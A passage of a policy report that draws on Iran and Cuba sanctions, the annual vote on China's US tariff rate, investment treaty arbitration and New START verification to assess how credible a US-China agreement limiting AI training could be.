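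The short waivers were only one of the reasons. Other American sanctions, over terrorism, missiles and human rights, remained in force throughout, and Iranian payments still could not pass through American banks. Iran's own banks were weak, and the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards had blacklisted the country. Nobody has separated these causes statistically. Total, however, showed how a company could respond to the risk of a policy change, by signing early and postponing most of its spending.

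European governments could not make up for the American withdrawal. In August 2018 the EU forbade its companies to comply with the restored sanctions, but they left Iran anyway, since losing the American market would have cost them far more than losing the Iranian one. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX in 2019. It completed one transaction, for a shipment of medical goods, and closed in 2023.

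### Snapback at the United Nations

The UN Security Council suspended its own sanctions on Iran under a different rule. Resolution 2231 of July 2015 contained a snapback, a procedure that restores suspended penalties without a new agreement. Any party to the deal could complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia and China usually protect Iran with a veto, but here a veto could only end the relief. The right to use the procedure would expire on October 18, 2025.

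Washington tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a party, and the Council took no action. That left the decision to Britain, France and Germany, which did not use snapback when Iran's enrichment rose to 20 and then 60 percent, because it would end what was left of the deal and could not be scaled down for a smaller breach. The American sanctions, which hurt Iran most, were already back in place.

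In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate obligation to declare its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The three European governments had to decide before the expiry date, and on August 28 they triggered snapback, while offering to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On September 19 only four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend it for six months failed a week later by the same margin. The sanctions returned on September 27.

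Iran, Russia and China declared the snapback of UN sanctions void. Snapback could restore the legal obligation without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either country comply, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil.

### A fifteen-day licence

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a large-scale attack on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum aimed at ending the war. According to American officials who read the draft to reporters, it called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and offered to waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The United States had withdrawn the same kind of relief in 2018.

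On June 22, the US Treasury issued a general licence, which anyone may use, allowing the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil and petrochemicals through August 21, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury issues general license for Iran to sell oil, petroleum products*. The end date matched the 60 days the US and Iran had given themselves to reach a final deal. Vice President JD Vance had said that Iran would readmit UN inspectors, while an Iranian spokesman described only "a very brief discussion" of the nuclear question, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US temporarily suspends Iran oil sanctions as nuclear inspectors return*.

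*US Revokes Iran Oil License* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the Treasury revoked the licence on July 7 and gave traders until July 17 to finish existing deals. A tanker needs about three weeks to sail from the Gulf to eastern China, so a trader who signed a contract on the licence's first day could barely have delivered the oil there in time, and one who signed a week later would have missed the deadline.

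On August 24, the Treasury also revoked two older licences along with other exemptions (Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026) links to the documents). One had allowed sports exchanges since 2013 and the other academic exchanges since 2014. Both had survived Trump's first term, but their long standing did not protect them either.

By early November the United States and Iran were quietly negotiating again, according to Salem's (2026) CNN report, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. An American official said Trump would be flexible on sanctions if the nuclear talks made progress, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*.

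In early December the talks were stalled, and the American navy was blockading Iran's ports. On December 6 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said of the Americans that "there is no trust" and that "every time we've negotiated with them, they've betrayed the process mid-negotiation", according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He did not rule out more talks. Araghchi has an interest in blaming Washington, and Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors before. But the June 2025 attack came two days before a scheduled round of talks, and Iran had once given up most of its enriched uranium in return for relief that lasted 28 months.

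### Cuba and the embargo no president can end

Presidents could give Iran relief but could not promise it would last, and they could not promise Cuba the main relief, an end to the trade embargo, at all. Congress wrote the existing embargo into law in the Helms-Burton Act of March 1996, passed weeks after Cuban fighters shot down two small planes flown by an exile group. Under the act, a president can start suspending the embargo only under a transitional government that excludes Fidel and Raúl Castro, and can end it only once Cuba has a democratically elected government.

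Title III of the same law lets Americans sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated from them, potentially including a Spanish hotel chain or a Canadian mining company. The U.S. government has certified almost 6,000 claims, worth about $1.9 billion before interest. The president can suspend the right to sue for up to six months at a time. Bill Clinton did so in 1996, and he and his successors renewed the suspension for more than twenty years.

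European governments came to rely on the repeated waivers of Title III of the Helms-Burton Act, which allows lawsuits over property confiscated by Cuba. The EU had challenged the act at the WTO, but it suspended the case in 1997 after the United States said it expected to keep renewing the waivers. That understanding could not bind later presidents. In early 2019, the Trump administration shortened the renewals to weeks, and it let lawsuits begin on May 2.

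Clinton had suspended only the right to sue, so companies could still incur liability. American cruise lines started sailing to Havana in 2016, after the Obama administration eased travel rules. In 2019 the former operator of the port's docks sued them over those voyages. In 2022 a federal judge ordered four companies to pay about $110 million each. An appeals court set aside most of that in 2024 because the operator's concession would have expired in 2004, and the Supreme Court later agreed to hear the case. Whatever the final award, the cruise lines spent years in court over voyages that the government had encouraged while the waiver was in force.

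Obama went as far in easing relations with Cuba as a president could without Congress. From December 2014 he restored diplomatic relations, reopened the embassy and used his licensing powers to allow more travel and trade. He asked Congress to lift the embargo, but it never voted to do so. No reform that left Cuba's government in place could end the embargo, so the government had little reason to offer major reforms.

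A president could revoke relief that a predecessor had granted. Trump tightened the rules again in 2017. On January 14, 2025, Biden announced that he would remove Cuba from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism and suspend Title III again, as part of an arrangement for Cuba to release 553 prisoners. Trump cancelled the removal six days later, on his first day back in office, and his administration withdrew the suspension before it took effect.

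A penalty is useful in bargaining only if the target believes that complying will end it. Congress could undermine that belief by writing AI restrictions on China into a statute without a waiver. The restrictions would be very credible, but no president could offer to lift them in return for limits on Chinese AI training.

### The annual vote on China's tariffs

Relief ended in Iran and Cuba, but these cases don't show how much the uncertainty itself mattered, because the penalties changed along with the expectations. American tariffs on China came closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty, because Congress made a yearly waiver permanent while the tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed.

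American law sets two tariff rates for most goods. Trading partners normally pay the low rate, while Communist countries paid the high one, which dates mostly from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. The Trade Act of 1974 lets the president give such countries the low rate a year at a time, and presidents did this for China from 1980. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress began to contest the renewals. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, report that the House voted on revoking China's low rate every year from 1990 to 2001, with an average of 38 percent of members in favor. The House passed the measure in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not pass it.

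China never lost the low rate, but companies worried that it would. The heads of 340 firms, including General Motors, IBM and Boeing, complained to Clinton about the threat. A representative of the toy maker Mattel told a House committee that the risk was small but the loss would be catastrophic, because toys would face a 70 percent tariff. In October 2000 Congress made the low rate permanent, effective when China joined the WTO in December 2001.

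A firm has to spend money on factories, designs and contacts before it can export, and it cannot recover that money if tariffs jump. Suppose a toy maker must spend 100 to enter the American market and would then earn 20 a year, with an 85 percent chance of staying in business from one year to the next. With no threat of a higher tariff, its expected total profit is 20/0.15 ≈ 133, so it enters. Now add a 13 percent chance each year that the high tariff permanently takes effect, cutting its profit to 4 a year. Its expected total profit falls to about 88, so it stays out, although today's tariff is the same. Even a firm whose expected profit covers its entry costs may prefer to wait for the next vote.

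Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, tested this mechanism on Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. The average low rate in 2000 was 4 percent, and they put the rate that China would otherwise have faced at 31 percent. Their figure is a logarithm, equivalent to a tariff of about 36 percent, which agrees with the 37 percent that Pierce and Schott report for 1999. For each of 3,211 industries they calculated how much of an exporter's profit the high rate would destroy:

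share of profit at risk = 1 − (τ₁/τ₂)³

Here τ₁ is one plus the low tariff and τ₂ is one plus the high tariff. The exponent reflects how readily buyers switch to other products when a price rises. For a toy that entered duty-free but risked a 70 percent tariff, the potential loss was 1 − (1/1.7)³, or about 80 percent of profit. The average potential loss across industries was 52 percent.

Once the threat ended, exports grew faster in industries with more profit at risk, as expected if the threat had been holding exports back. The average share of profit at risk was 30 percent in the third of industries with the least at risk and 64 percent in the rest. After allowing for changes in tariffs and transport costs, the estimates imply that this difference made exports grow about 29 percent more in the more exposed group. The effect appeared only in industries where exporters had to sink money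 in advance. That fits Iran's experience, where oil sales recovered but gas fields did not.

Handley and Limão estimate that removing the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38 percent. That was over a third of their growth in those five years. Removing the threat also lowered American prices, which benefited consumers as much as a permanent cut of 13 percentage points in tariffs on Chinese goods would have.

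Permanent status removed the risk of a tariff jump and lowered the average tariff that exporters could expect over time. Handley and Limão separated the two effects by estimating what exports would have been if tariffs had been fixed at that average instead of the low rate. About 71 percent of the export gain would still have occurred, so most of it came from certainty.

The model also gives the probability of losing the low rate that exporters seem to have assumed, about 13 percent a year, even though presidents had renewed the rate without a failure for two decades by 2001. Handley and Limão concede that they cannot defend any particular value, since the event never happened. But the number gives a rough idea of how much a good record under a yearly waiver reassures exporters. Suppose Beijing judged that an AI deal had the same 87 percent chance of surviving each year. With the other base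 values unchanged, δ would be 0.783, R about 3.6 and p × R about 1.8, well short of the temptation of 3.

### Jobs, and objections to the studies

Pierce and Schott studied the effect on American manufacturing employment, which fell 18 percent between March 2001 and March 2007. They measured each industry's exposure by the gap between the high and low tariffs, which averaged 33 percentage points, and compared employment in industries with large and small gaps before and after the change. An industry at the 75th percentile of exposure (a gap of 40 points) lost about 8 percent more of its jobs than one at the 25th percentile (23 points). Imports of the affected products from China rose by about 19 percent relative to imports of the same products from elsewhere.

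Most of the variation in the gap, 79 percent, comes from tariffs that Congress set in 1930, so nobody could have chosen them with the industries of 2001 in mind. In the EU, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980, industry employment after 2000 showed no relationship with the American tariff gap.

Pierce and Schott acknowledge that their job estimates do not measure the total number of jobs lost because of the law. The estimates compare industries with one another, so anything that affected all industries equally drops out.

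A more general objection is that China made many other reforms when it joined the WTO. It cut import tariffs, relaxed export licensing and opened further to foreign investment. If those reforms had caused the export boom, Chinese sales to other rich markets should have followed the same pattern, but Handley and Limão found no link between the American threat and Chinese exports to the EU and Japan. American imports from Taiwan did not follow the pattern either. Taiwan joined the WTO at almost the same time but had never faced a yearly vote.

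Some of the growth after 2001 could be a slow response to the tariff cut of 1980. The industries with the highest threatened tariffs were also the ones that gained most when China first received the low rate that year. VoxChina's *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, which summarizes a study of sixty years of US-China trade, finds that the tariff gap had a persistent effect on imports. However, Handley and Limão found no significant link between exposure and export growth from 1996 to 1999, and exposed industries pulled ahead only from 2002, which counts against this being the whole explanation.

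The direction of the effect is much better established than its exact size, which also depends on the model. An earlier version of the study, *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (Handley and Limão 2013), estimated that the end of the threat accounted for 22 to 30 percent of Chinese exports to the United States after China joined the WTO.

### How the security ended

Permanent status protected Chinese exporters for about sixteen years. From July 2018, Trump put additional tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301, the law on unfair trade practices. He did not have to change the law of 2000, because Chinese goods still qualified for the low rate and the new tariffs were added to it. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the tariffs broke its rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which it had already disabled, so the ruling never took effect. Biden kept the tariffs, and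 the emergency tariffs of 2025 and the trade truce with its expiry dates followed.

Congress had closed one route to higher tariffs but left others open. Section 301 dates from 1974, but before 2018 few exporters expected a president to use it against most U.S. imports from China. A guarantee for AI would have the same problem if it ruled out only one restriction and a later president could achieve the same result with another.

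The backlash against permanent status was also partly a result of its success. The growth in trade that made the promise valuable to China eliminated jobs in American industries, and politicians of both parties turned against the law. Around the law's twentieth anniversary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends it, noted that critics accused Congress of having approved it without proper scrutiny. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended repeal.

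Handley and Limão simulated a wider version of this reversal in 2017. They estimated that if the United States threatened all its trading partners as it had threatened China before 2002, American consumers would lose a third as much as they would if the country stopped trading altogether, even if no tariff rose. Washington later went beyond threats and raised tariffs. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 22 percent in 2017 to about 13 percent in 2024, although some Chinese products now reach the United States through Vietnam and Mexico.

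## What investment treaties show about binding promises

Iran, Cuba and China could not make the United States compensate them when it withdrew relief it had granted, but many foreign investors can claim compensation from a government that breaks a promise. Governments have signed 3,369 agreements on foreign investment, of which 2,661 were in force at the end of 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Most of these agreements let a company take a government to international arbitration without asking its own government for help. If binding promises change what others believe, companies should invest more in countries that sign these treaties.

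### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described the investor's problem as an obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a copper mine needs a foreign company's money and expertise, so it offers low taxes and few restrictions. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move the shafts and smelters if the terms get worse. Local engineers learn to run them, and terms that once seemed necessary start to look too generous.

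In 1971 Chile nationalized its largest copper mines, which belonged mainly to the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott. Officials calculated that past "excess profits" exceeded the compensation due for the biggest mines, so Chile at first offered nothing for them. Governments can also take value from foreign investors less openly. Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, lists higher taxes and fees, new labor requirements and selective enforcement of the law.

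A 2007 Spanish decree guaranteed solar plants a fixed price for their electricity for 25 years, far above the market price, and investors built more than 2,500 megawatts of capacity in 2008 alone. The subsidies became very expensive just as the financial crisis hit public finances. Governments of both main parties began cutting them in 2010, and in 2013 Spain abolished the guaranteed price, even for plants already running.

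### How a treaty changes the bargain

In a bilateral investment treaty (BIT), two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Each usually agrees to treat them no worse than its own companies, to give them "fair and equitable treatment", to pay compensation if it takes their property, and to let them move their profits abroad.

In the stronger treaties, the government that hosts the investment agrees to arbitration in advance, so it cannot block a case later. If it refuses to take part, the arbitrators can decide without it. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. More than 150 countries have agreed to treat its awards like final judgments of their own courts, so an investor who wins can try to seize the government's property abroad.

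Investment treaties also protect investors after a government withdraws. Most contain a sunset clause that covers existing investments for years after the treaty ends, and in India's treaties this period ranged from 5 to 20 years. Arms control treaties, by comparison, usually require a few months' notice before withdrawal.

The Spanish cuts show that a treaty can give investors legal recourse when a government goes back on a concession it granted by decree. Spanish investors challenged the cuts in Spain's courts and lost in the Supreme Court. Many foreign investors could bring claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments. They filed about fifty, and tribunals have ruled for the investors in most of the cases decided so far.

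UNCTAD counted 1,463 known treaty cases against 137 countries by the end of 2025. Investors won money in 29 percent of the concluded cases, governments won 38 percent, and the two sides settled 17 percent. Most of the others ended without a ruling.

These figures give a rough idea of what arbitration adds to the test for credibility. In the politically fragile deal described earlier, the future value of the deal (R) was 2.08 and the temptation (T) was 3. A company notices at once when a government takes its mine, so p is 1, and the promise holds if the penalty C is at least 0.92. Suppose a government that loses in arbitration has to repay its whole gain of 3, and a settlement costs it half as much. The expected penalty is then

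C = 0.29 × 3 + 0.17 × 1.5 ≈ 1.13

so the promise holds. But if the government expects to avoid paying half the time, C falls to about 0.56 and the promise fails. The 29 percent covers disputes of every kind, and a company that had lost its mine outright would have a stronger case than most.

Whether governments pay arbitration awards is important, and Spain has refused to pay most of those against it, which exceed €1 billion. In March 2025 the European Commission ruled that paying one of them would be illegal state aid. Investors are trying to seize Spanish property through American, Australian and other courts, but embassies and most other public property are usually immune from seizure.

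Pressure from the investor's home government can help get awards paid. Argentina refused for years to pay awards won by American and other companies. The United States suspended trade preferences for Argentine goods in 2012, and the following year Argentina settled five awards with government bonds.

### Contracts with a single government

Investors can also write their own protection into a contract. In 1993 the Indian state of Maharashtra agreed to buy electricity from a power station that the American company Enron planned at Dabhol. The opposition won the state election in 1995 and cancelled the project after construction had begun. Enron started arbitration in London, as its contract allowed, and in 1996 the new government revived the project at a lower price. The contract gave Enron something to bargain with, although it did not stop the new government from breaking the state's promise.

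Yackee (2008), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of (International) Law*, argues that contracts between investors and host states make many investment treaties redundant. These contracts often name the same arbitration bodies as the treaties, and foreign courts can enforce the awards in the same way. The contracts are also most common in mining and infrastructure, where there is the most danger of an obsolescing bargain, in which the state demands better terms once the investor has sunk its capital.

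On this view, a treaty adds most for investors who never negotiate with the government, such as the owners of Spanish solar plants. It covers all of them on the same terms, while a contract protects only companies important enough to get one.

### Whether treaties attract investment

Early studies suggested that investment treaties brought developing countries large gains in foreign direct investment, the money companies put into businesses they own or control abroad. According to Yackee, Neumayer and Spess found in 2005 that developing countries could nearly double their share of the world total by signing many treaties. Salacuse and Sullivan estimated in the same year that a treaty with the United States brought a developing country an additional $1 billion a year.

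These studies grouped treaties that let investors start arbitration with those that did not. Yackee read nearly 1,000 treaties involving the 18 largest sources of investment and classified a treaty as strong if investors could bring a wide range of disputes to arbitration on their own. He compared investment with the numbers of strong and weak treaties in force, controlling for market size, growth, inflation and democracy.

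Strong treaties had a significant effect in only one of the study's four basic models. In that model, having a strong treaty with every major source of investment, rather than with none, raised inflows by just 9 percent. Weak treaties seemed to have a larger effect, which makes little sense if arbitration is what attracts investment. Strong treaties had no significant effect in any model that also accounted for privatization, capital controls and political risk insurance.

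Insurance from the World Bank's guarantee agency did have a significant effect in all four of those models. Insurance compensates investors even if the host government refuses to pay, which arbitration does not guarantee. Investors also insure projects they already plan to build, which may explain part of the link.

Other studies found that treaties increased investment. In 2009, Andrew Kerner distinguished two effects: a treaty protects the partner country's investors, and it signals to everyone else that the government intends to treat investors well. After correcting for differences between countries that sign treaties and those that do not, Kerner found that treaties increased investment both from partner countries and from elsewhere, according to PoliSciData's *Investment Treaties Boost FDI*.

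Tobin and Rose-Ackerman (2011), in *When BITs have some bite*, studied 97 countries from 1984 to 2007 and found that bilateral investment treaties (BITs) attracted investment only alongside adequate domestic institutions. A country's treaties also attracted less investment as other countries signed more of them. Zhu, Kim and Hwang (2025), in *The impact of heterogeneity in bilateral investment treaties on foreign direct investment*, found a similar role for institutions in 203 countries from 2009 to 2021. Higher-quality treaties raised investment, and did so more in countries with good institutions.

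Pooling the studies gives a much smaller estimate. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and can correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favor positive results. Bellak's method rests on the model

reported effect = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

An imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. If researchers mainly publish significant results, the least precise studies will report the largest effects. Suppose studies with a standard error of 10 points report an average gain of 20 percent, and those with a standard error of 5 report 11 percent. Extending the line through these two averages to a standard error of zero gives the corrected estimate, β₀, of 2 percent.

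Bellak applied this correction to 40 studies. Before correction, the average effects ranged from 4 to 13 percent. After correction, a treaty raised annual investment by 2.3 percent, as Brada and colleagues report, and Bellak judged the effect negligible. For a country that receives $1 billion a year from its treaty partner, the gain would be $23 million of private investment, of which the government collects only a fraction in taxes. By contrast, about 60 percent of investors' damages claims exceeded $100 million, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2025* (2025).

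Brada and colleagues later pooled 2,107 estimates of how investment treaties affect foreign investment, from 74 studies covering 1970 to 2017, including 28 published in 2015 or later. To combine studies that measured investment in different ways, they converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together when other influences stay fixed. The average effect was so small that they treated it as zero, although investment from developed countries appeared to respond more. They did not rule out a real positive effect that existing methods are too imprecise to detect.

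### Why the results conflict

The investment data are part of the trouble. Official figures leave out money that a foreign company borrows locally, and they often record the last country the money passed through instead of its original source. Singapore and Mauritius supplied more than half of the investment India recorded between 2013 and mid-2019, largely because companies from elsewhere route money through them for tax reasons. American companies have also invested in India through Mauritius and the Netherlands, since the United States has no investment treaty with India. A study that compares countries with and without treaties would count this money in the wrong group.

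Selection is another difficulty, as it was in the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII. Many countries signed treaties while they were also privatizing industries and lifting investment restrictions, so it is hard to tell which change brought in the investment.

The treaties also differ greatly in their dispute settlement provisions. Germany signed the first modern investment treaty with Pakistan in 1959 and had signed more than 50 with developing countries by 1984, but Yackee found that none of its treaties then in force let investors start arbitration over a wide range of disputes. Frenkel and Walter (2017), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, scored the dispute settlement provisions of 1,676 treaties. Contrary to Yackee, they found that stronger provisions were associated with more investment. Bauerle Danzman (2016) found that strong arbitration clauses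 had their largest effect on infrastructure, where a company's assets are hardest to move.

Investors may also pay less attention to treaties than lawyers assume. In a small 1976 survey cited by Yackee, only 16 percent of executives were familiar with the ICSID system and 4 percent thought it gave adequate safeguards. Law firms have since made arbitration far better known, but the promises remain vague, and a manager choosing a factory site cannot easily predict what "fair and equitable treatment" will require in fifteen years. By contrast, the end of the yearly vote on China's tariffs had a much larger measured effect, and it removed a specific threat that exporters could calculate to the percentage point.

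India provides a cleaner test. It had 87 investment treaties and decided to end nearly all of them after investors began to sue it. It ended most of them as soon as their terms allowed. Those terms had usually been set years or decades earlier, so the timing had little to do with how much each partner was investing. *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment* (Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin, 2023) found a significant fall in investment from the countries affected. In quarterly data on 44 terminations between 2013 and 2019, the fall was more than 30 percent relative to countries whose treaty status did not change.

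That figure overstates what India lost. Its total inflows fell by only about 9 percent in 2017, the year with the most terminations, and investment from countries that kept their treaties rose. Some companies probably rerouted their money through those countries, which still suggests they valued the protection. The fall was concentrated in mergers and buyouts, while investment in new projects hardly changed. If the obsolescing bargain were the main worry, investment in new projects should have fallen most. However, companies plan new projects years ahead, and the sunset clauses still protected additions to existing ones.

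Public Citizen's *Termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties Has Not Negatively Affected Countries' Foreign Direct Investment Inflows* takes the opposite view. The American campaign group, which opposes investor arbitration, looked at five countries that had ended treaties and found that investment from the former treaty partner rose after more than half of the terminations. This before-and-after count cannot show how much more investment would have come if the treaties had stayed in force.

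China's investment treaties seem to have increased investment. *The Limits of Diplomacy by Treaty* (2024) compared countries before and after they concluded one and found more investment between the partners afterwards. Earlier research on most other countries' programs suggested that treaties brought little new investment but perhaps better political relations.

The studies behind the near-zero average measure how investors respond to these promises, not how well governments keep them. A promise can restrain a government even if investors ignore it when they decide where to build.

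### What happens when investors sue

*Contingent Credibility* (Allee and Peinhardt 2011) argues that an investment treaty's value depends on how the government behaves after signing it. Using data from 1984 to 2007 on all countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it found that treaties raised investment only for governments that investors had not taken to ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes. Investment fell when a government faced a case, and fell further if the government lost.

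An ICSID case is public and fairly easy for other companies to interpret, so arbitration both punishes a broken promise and informs them about it. But a case can also result from an aggressive company, or from a financial crisis that would have driven investors away anyway.

Governments often signed investment treaties without thinking much about these costs. *When the Claim Hits* (Poulsen and Aisbett 2013) found that developing countries often ignored the risks until an investor brought a claim against them. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, a study of about 300 treaties that governments had changed or ended, found that exposure to claims led governments either to renegotiate for more freedom to regulate or to leave the treaties. Effective enforcement can therefore reduce governments' support for a rule.

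Politics also affects how tightly governments bind themselves. *Play the scramble, avoid the backlash?*, from Copenhagen Business School, reports Yumi Park's finding that between 1980 and 2020, right-wing governments in developing countries accepted more restrictive treaty terms, while left-wing governments that signed treaties negotiated looser terms. A government that wants to bind its successors will accept stricter terms, but those successors are also more likely to want to leave the treaty.

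### Leaving, and the Energy Charter exits

UNCTAD counted at least 600 investment treaties terminated by the end of 2025. Many ended by consent or because a new agreement replaced them, and only three of the nine that ended in 2025 did so because one side withdrew.

A country can leave the Energy Charter Treaty with one year's notice, but investments made before its exit stay protected for 20 more years. Italy left in January 2016 and that year refused the British oil company Rockhopper a production permit for a field off the Italian coast. Rockhopper could still sue in 2017, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190 million plus interest. An ICSID committee annulled the award in June 2025 for a reason unrelated to Italy's exit: one arbitrator had not disclosed criminal proceedings against him.

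Other governments left because they thought the treaty protected coal, oil and gas companies against climate policy. France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, Britain in April 2025 and the European Union that June. Older investments in the EU keep some protection until 2045, 20 years after the EU left. Investors filed three new cases under the treaty in 2025, including one by an investor from one EU country against another EU country. EU governments hold that the treaty does not cover such disputes, but tribunals have usually disagreed.

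A sunset clause binds a government that leaves a treaty on its own, but the treaty's parties can remove the clause together. *Breaking Free* (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues, 2024) advises governments ending a treaty to agree with their partner to neutralize the clause. In 2020, 23 EU countries neutralized these clauses when they ended more than 100 investment treaties with one another.

The sunset clause can also make leaving a treaty easier. Wu (2024) studied 473 treaties across 112 countries and argues in *Strategized Exit* that a long sunset period, contrary to its original purpose, may benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. Such a country can end the treaty without alarming existing investors.

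### What carries over to AI

Advance consent to arbitration could work in an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed at signing that outside experts could examine a complaint, neither could block an inquiry by withholding permission after a suspicious event. Other governments would also learn from a public finding, much as other companies learn from an ICSID case. This publicity would matter less than it does in investment, because a country that mistreats one company may lose hundreds of others, while Washington and Beijing mainly need to convince each other.

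Obligations that survive withdrawal could work for some AI commitments. A government that received chips under an AI deal could remain bound by the deal's rules on those chips after it left. A cap on training would be harder to keep in force for years, because a country outside the agreement might overtake both members in that time. The Energy Charter's clause also has force only because arbitrators outside the departing government's control can still hear claims.

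Private enforcement would mostly not carry over to AI commitments. An investor sues because it has lost money and can recover it, without needing its government to risk a diplomatic quarrel. A secret training run harms a rival country, and no private company could easily prove what it had lost. American laboratories would often gain if a limit on training collapsed, so they would be more likely to sue to end the limit than to enforce it.

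The closest match in AI is a company that builds a data center abroad, which faces the same risk as the owner of a mine. Investment treaties already cover many such projects, but the United States and China have no such treaty with each other. They negotiated one from 2008 to 2017 without finishing it.

An AI agreement would therefore depend on one government bringing a case against the other. Governments have been moving toward this weaker form of enforcement even for investment. According to UNCTAD, 42 percent of the agreements signed since 2021 allow only governments to bring cases, and the recent American agreements on reciprocal trade have no binding dispute settlement. Brazil has long avoided investor arbitration, and a study of the country, *The (Political) Economics of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, concludes that leaving disputes to governments makes its agreements less effective.

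Even a government that won its case would have trouble collecting. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which the Russian state had dismantled. Russia fought the award in Dutch courts until its last appeal there failed in October 2025, and it has not paid. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbors. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 without receiving any reparations.

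Argentina paid partly because the United States could threaten its exports. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger partner that could do the same to it, although each can hurt the other's trade. Money would also be a poor remedy. A company can use an award to replace a lost mine, but a country that has fallen behind because its rival secretly broke a pause cannot buy back the lost time.

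## How compliance is verified in arms control and in AI

Compensation could not restore a lost lead in AI, so a country needs to learn of a rival's secret program in time to respond. Verification means collecting evidence, by inspection or technical means, that a party is keeping its promise. In the credibility test, verification raises p, the chance of detection. Perfect detection would double the largest temptation at which a promise still holds in the base case, from 4.5 to 9.

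Inspectors can make even a weak check more likely to detect a violation by repeating it. If they have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret training program, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). But they have only a 47 percent chance of finding it within six months, and the program may be finished by then.

Verification does little to stop a state that leaves openly, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

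### New START

New START became the most closely monitored agreement between the United States and Russia in this century. From February 2018 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Under New START, the United States and Russia watched each other with satellites, and the treaty barred each from interfering with the other's. Twice a year, each declared how many warheads it had deployed, in total and at each base. In between, they notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. They had 48 hours to report that a missile had left its factory, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reports 1,800 notifications in the first year.

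Inspectors then checked the declarations on site. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

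If Russia had secretly put additional warheads on 5 percent of its missiles, inspectors who picked ten missiles a year at random would have had a 40 percent chance of finding an overloaded one within a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 79 percent chance within three years. With 20 percent overloaded, the chance within one year would have been 89 percent. Inspectors would therefore probably have found a large violation quickly, but might have missed a small one for years.

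Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia then stopped sending data and notifications, and within months the United States withheld its own. Washington held that the suspension had no legal effect, but inspections never resumed.

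Russia said it would still respect the limits. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows what a government can learn about its rival without inspections. It expressed high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last shared data, and Washington could not rule out that it had exceeded that limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and spies could rule out a large breach, but only declarations and inspections could have reduced the remaining doubt, and the report acknowledged that even these would not have removed it entirely.

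New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. It expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a new and better treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that no talks were under way. Twelve days later, a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that the two governments were informally keeping to the old limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

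On-site inspections under New START worked for nine years, until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. Inspections of AI data centers would be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan.

### Inspections and military secrets

Few rivals have accepted as much inspection as New START allowed. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets that would help the inspecting state win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

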